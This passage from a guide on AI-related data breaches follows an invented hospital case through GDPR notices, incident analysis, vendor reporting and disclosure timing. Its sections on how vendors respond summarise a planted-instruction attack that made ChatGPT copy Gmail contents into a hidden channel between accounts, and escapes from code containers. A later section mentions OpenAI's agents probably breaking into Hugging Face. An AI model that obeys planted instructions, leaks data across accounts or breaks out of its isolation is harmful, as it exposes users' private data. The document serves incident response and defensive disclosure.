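The duty to tell the people affected begins at a higher level of risk than the duty to tell the authority. The EDPB says the higher threshold protects people from unnecessary notices, but also that a breach can severely affect even one person. The group should tell the nurse even if an assessor scores the severity of M-553 as medium rather than high. Two colleagues already know about her restriction, and she can't respond to a remark or a changed shift if she doesn't know why it happened.

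The law requires a description of the breach in clear and plain language, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken. It also expects a separate message, not a paragraph in a staff newsletter. For the nurse, a conversation followed by a letter would be best. The letter might say:

> From 16 March to 29 May, staff on your ward could access a summary of part of your personnel file that our AI assistant had saved. The assistant told two colleagues that you have a medical restriction on night work. It may have told two other people, but we no longer have the answers it gave them. We have deleted the summary and are searching for copies. Please tell us if anyone has mentioned this to you or treated you differently.

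The last sentence gives her something useful to do, since the usual advice to change a password wouldn't help here. It could also help the investigation, because a remark by someone outside the ward would suggest there is a copy that the group hasn't found. Someone from the privacy team should speak to her instead of the ward manager, who is one of the recipients. An email could create another copy if the assistant searches staff mailboxes.

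The group also has to speak to the people who received the information. It should ask them to delete any saved answers, not to pass the information on, and to confirm both in writing. It has to word this request carefully for the ward manager and U-1764, who may never have read anything about the restriction.

The decision is closer for the other employees in the folder. If the log is complete and shows that nobody retrieved their files, a high risk is unlikely and the GDPR doesn't require the group to tell them. The group may still want to send them a short message saying that their files were searchable for 49 days and that the log shows no improper retrieval. Some people will worry unnecessarily, but they would probably hear about the incident from colleagues anyway, in less accurate detail. If the log had gaps, the case for telling them would be much stronger, especially for those whose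 files contain a diagnosis. The authority can order the group to tell people if it disagrees, so the register should include the log search and the reasons for the decision.

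## Reporting the flaw to vendors and sharing the incident

By 11 June, the authority knows whose files the invented hospital group exposed and for how long, but not why the permission sync wrote a wrong label or why the assistant saved part of a personnel file where a whole ward could read it. A breach notice can be complete without those explanations. Suppose the group bought its sync software and its memory component from different suppliers. Neither supplier receives the notice, and other hospitals may run the same software with the same fault, so the group also needs to write a technical report.

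### What a technical report should explain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and sorts the causes of an incident into three kinds. The table applies these to the hospital.

| Kind of cause | What it covers | Invented hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools) | The sync labelled a restricted folder "all staff". The memory component set a scope without consulting the source system's permissions. |
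| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | A ward manager's question retrieved two passages from a personnel file. |
| Cognitive errors | Visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The assistant saved a confidential detail that nobody had asked it to keep. |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe faults in what the agent does, without assuming that it thinks as people do. They accept that a cause can fit more than one category, and advise choosing the one that best helps to find a remedy. If the hospital treats the saved summary as a cognitive error, the obvious remedy is to give the model better instructions. If the hospital treats it as a scaffolding fault, the remedy is to check who may read the source, which works whatever the model saves.

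The evidence investigators need to establish causes is often too sensitive to circulate. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in the report from what the developer or operator should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Complete inputs and outputs of every component, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
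| System | Exact versions, links to public documentation, settings such as the random seed | Design and training documents, change logs and, in severe cases, access to the system itself |
| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and reach, what it collects about users | Each call and its result, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after |

To cover retrieval and memory, this list needs separate entries for a chunk's access label, a memory's scope and the links from a memory to its sources. Those fields revealed the hospital's fault.

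Ezell and colleagues argue that existing reporting misses most of this evidence. Public databases rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, which rarely include logs. Developers have the logs but little incentive to share what they find. Regulators can demand the logs, but mandatory reporting was only beginning in 2025. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Paeth and colleagues in which the same self-driving vehicle had two accidents, one caused by unexpected braking and the other by a misread stop sign. A database without those details could list both as collisions with the same technical cause. Similarly, the description "personnel data disclosed by an assistant" would fit both a leak caused by a stale label and one caused by an overly wide memory scope.

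They are persuasive about the missing evidence. It is less certain that their categories lead investigators to the right causes, because they apply them to only one security case, EchoLeak, using only public information. They also rely heavily on the reasoning that models write before acting, though they acknowledge that it doesn't always match how the model reached its output.

### The hospital's report on one page

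The group should send both suppliers a short warning on 2 June, when it traces the summary to the permission fault. The fuller report below is dated 12 June, after the group removes the last known copy.

| Item | Entry (invented) | Redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Restricted files became searchable by all staff. The assistant saved part of one in a shared memory, where it remained after the files were closed. | None |
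| Evidence | Leak confirmed for two readers and probable for two more. Other files exposed, with no known reader. | Replace user numbers with "reader A" and so on |
| Duration | Files: 2 March to 20 April, 49 days. Memory copies: 16 March to 10 June, 86 days. | Exact dates for suppliers only; publish the number of days |
| Versions | Sync software, memory component, model and index, with their settings | Product names stay out of the public version until there is a fix |
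| Sequence | The sync writes a wrong label; a question retrieves two chunks; the assistant saves a summary for a team; three later answers use it; a copy enters a personal memory. | Remove ward, file and memory numbers |
| Data | Sensitive employment information about one person | Omit the nurse's job, her restriction and all original wording, for suppliers too |
| Known causes | Wrong access label; memory scope set without consulting the source system | None |
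| Unknown causes | Why the sync failed; why the assistant saved this passage. The text of that conversation has expired. | None |
| Reproduction | Test folder containing the file of an invented employee, with the same software versions | None needed, because the data are false |
| Repairs | Label corrected, summary and copy deleted, named stores searched on stated dates | Remove search terms |
| Evidence kept | Retrieval metadata, the memory record and two answers | Do not attach; give a contact |
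| Questions | Which versions have the fault? Have other customers seen it? | None |

Colleagues could still recognise the nurse from the other details if only her name were removed. Screenshots carry the same risk, and a shared link to the conversation would let anyone who received the report open the original answer.

The reproduction entry is the most useful to a vendor. If the flaw recurs with an invented file, engineers can study the full prompt, the label and the saved memory without seeing any real person's data. If it doesn't recur, the group can let an investigator inspect the real records under supervision instead of emailing them.

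### Where to send it

Only the supplier can repair its product, so it should hear about the flaw first. The other channels help outsiders learn about the flaw or the incident. The last column gives the start date for the last two channels and, for each of the others, a date when it was demonstrably in use.

| Channel | What it accepts | Accidental leaks? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's security team or bug bounty | Faults in the vendor's own products | Yes, in at least one OpenAI case | September 2026 (OpenAI) |
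| CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws | A flaw in a product; often the vendor assigns the identifier | Yes, if a product flaw caused the leak | June 2025 (EchoLeak) |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents from news reports and submissions | Yes | 2025 |
| OECD's AI incidents monitor | Incidents and hazards found in the news | Yes | January 2026 |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Reports from organisations, which members see in anonymised form | Ask first, since MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attacks | October 2024 |
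| OECD's common reporting framework | No reports directly; it is a list of 29 criteria for other people's forms | Yes, under the OECD's definition of an incident | February 2025 |

Except for the vendor's, these dates are too old to show that a channel was still taking reports in late 2026. The group should check a channel's submission page before preparing a report for it.

The hospital could get a CVE identifier if the sync software mishandles inherited permissions, but not if one of its own administrators chose the wrong setting. The public databases don't make this distinction. For example, the AI Incident Database includes a case in which a chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities without being attacked.

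Ezell and colleagues quote OECD definitions that fit the difference between a leak and an exposure fairly well. An AI *incident* leads to harm, including a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. A *hazard* could plausibly lead to an incident. M-553 would be an incident, and the files that nobody improperly retrieved would be a hazard.

Public entries can blur that distinction. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a flaw in ChatGPT's memory and connectors, which the security company Radware discovered and OpenAI patched in December 2025. The entry says that data theft had already occurred, but it names no victim and software wrote the summary, so it is weak evidence of a real leak. Organisations that submit their own cases should state the strength of the evidence in the first sentence, because summaries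 are least likely to omit it there.

The terms of a bug bounty may restrict what the reporter can say. An organisation that must inform a regulator and the people affected can't agree to stay silent, so it should read the terms before submitting a report or write to the security team directly.

### How vendors have responded

An accidental leak is hard to report because the vendor may think the model made it up. Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher, was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like someone else's medical information. In *URGENT* (2026), he describes reporting it through Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bug bounty. A reviewer closed his first report as "Not reproducible", and his second was marked as a duplicate. After a further report, OpenAI reopened the case, saying that an internal review had validated a technical issue that occurred "only in narrow conditions".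 It fixed the issue, gave the report the highest priority and paid him $2,000.

Uzonyi's account is inconsistent about whether the patient was real. According to its abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data came from another user, but according to a later line, it did not. The case therefore establishes that there was a flaw, which OpenAI took seriously, but a leak remains only a possibility. The case also shows that some reporting forms are poorly suited to flaws found by accident. The title of his report describes the problem as "prompt injection", although he had injected nothing.

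He recommends that someone with access to the vendor's internal logs check such reports before anyone closes them. This is sensible because asking the same question again may never recreate a rare fault. Precise names and dates give the vendor something to look up, though they aren't proof. The reporter can help by giving the exact time, the time zone and the conversation's identifier, which Ezell and colleagues say OpenAI can use to find the matching logs.

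Reporting is easier for researchers who can demonstrate a flaw on demand. In September 2026 the security company Check Point disclosed a hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT runs code in containers, isolated environments that can't contact one another directly. But containers from different accounts all fetched software through one internal service, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*. Any container could attach a note to an item there, and any other container could read it.

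In Check Point's test, planted instructions made one user's ChatGPT read email from a connected Gmail account and leave the contents in such a note for another account to collect. The user saw an ordinary answer. medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) reports that the only visible sign was a label beside the answer, which the system logged after ChatGPT had read the data.

OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service. The channel had already stopped working by the time Check Point completed its report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). Security Arsenal, a security firm's blog, lists no reported abuse and no CVE identifier. If that is right, the flaw was an exposure, and customers have no standard identifier to search for.

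Many leak reports go unanswered. In 2025, the security company Wiz looked for passwords and access keys that companies on the Forbes AI 50 list had left on GitHub, the site where developers share code. SecurityWeek reported that 65% of those with a presence on GitHub had leaked some. One exposed key opened about a thousand private models, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025). Wiz tried to notify every company affected, but its *Exposure Report* states that almost half of the notices failed to arrive or got no response. The voice-software company ElevenLabs and LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, fixed their leaks promptly.

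The figure covers leaked credentials at no more than 50 companies, so it doesn't measure how vendors handle retrieval or memory faults. Vendors may handle those faults worse, because they can test a leaked key in seconds but have to investigate a strange answer. Wiz found that many of the companies had no official channel for reports of leaked credentials. A customer should therefore have a security contact named in its contract before it needs one.

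### When to publish

With a hosted assistant, only the vendor can fix the flaw, so publishing the method early mostly helps attackers. Researchers who found flaws in ChatGPT have generally waited to publish.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Fixes Flaw That Left Gmail Data Vulnerable* covers a flaw that Radware found in Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent. Check Point found a hidden route from ChatGPT's code containers to the internet. The Hacker News (2026) gives the repair date for that flaw, and Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) gives the finding's publication date. Check Point later found a leak that worked despite Lockdown mode, a setting meant to block such routes. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* gives OpenAI's repair date for that leak, and *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли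 утекать даже без их участия* gives the publication date.

| Flaw in ChatGPT | Fixed | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email read by Deep Research | 3 September 2025 | 18 September 2025 | 15 days |
| Route out of the code containers | 20 February 2026 | 30 March 2026 | 38 days |
| Channel between accounts | Before Check Point finished its report | By 9 September 2026 | Unknown |
| Leak despite Lockdown mode | 18 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 48 days |

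Delaying publication can leave customers without evidence, because their logs keep expiring. Suppose a customer keeps full text for 30 days, as the invented hospital group does, and first hears of a flaw on the day of publication. After the Deep Research announcement, it would still have text from the last 15 days before the repair. After a delay of 38 or 48 days, it would have no text from before the repair and could never read what its users' assistants had sent out. Metadata kept for 180 days would survive in all three cases.

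As soon as a vendor confirms a flaw, it can avoid most of this loss by privately telling customers which dates are affected and which records to save. The warning needn't explain how the attack works, and it can recommend a temporary precaution, such as disconnecting mailboxes. Publication should still follow, partly because vendors don't always tell their customers, as with the missing file names in Copilot's audit log. Publication also lets other companies look for the same design. Check Point warns that other AI platforms could have a similar shared service.

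The channel between accounts is a harder case. According to medianet, Check Point says it demonstrated this weakness before the activity that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that both cases originated in the same internal service. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers that break-in, which OpenAI's agents probably carried out on 11–13 July. If Check Point is right, at least about two months passed between its demonstration and publication.

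Earlier publication might have put pressure on OpenAI, but customers could not have closed the service themselves. The claim is a stronger argument for the vendor to act quickly than for earlier publication. Once someone shows that supposedly isolated containers can communicate, the vendor should restrict the shared service at once and look for other uses of it.

Waiting makes less sense when people are already exploiting a flaw or the vendor doesn't answer. The hospital could then contact the incident response team its country has designated under NIS2 to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, normally publishes flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The hospital should use its first message to agree a disclosure date with its suppliers, because its own legal deadlines still apply if they don't reply or the fix is late.
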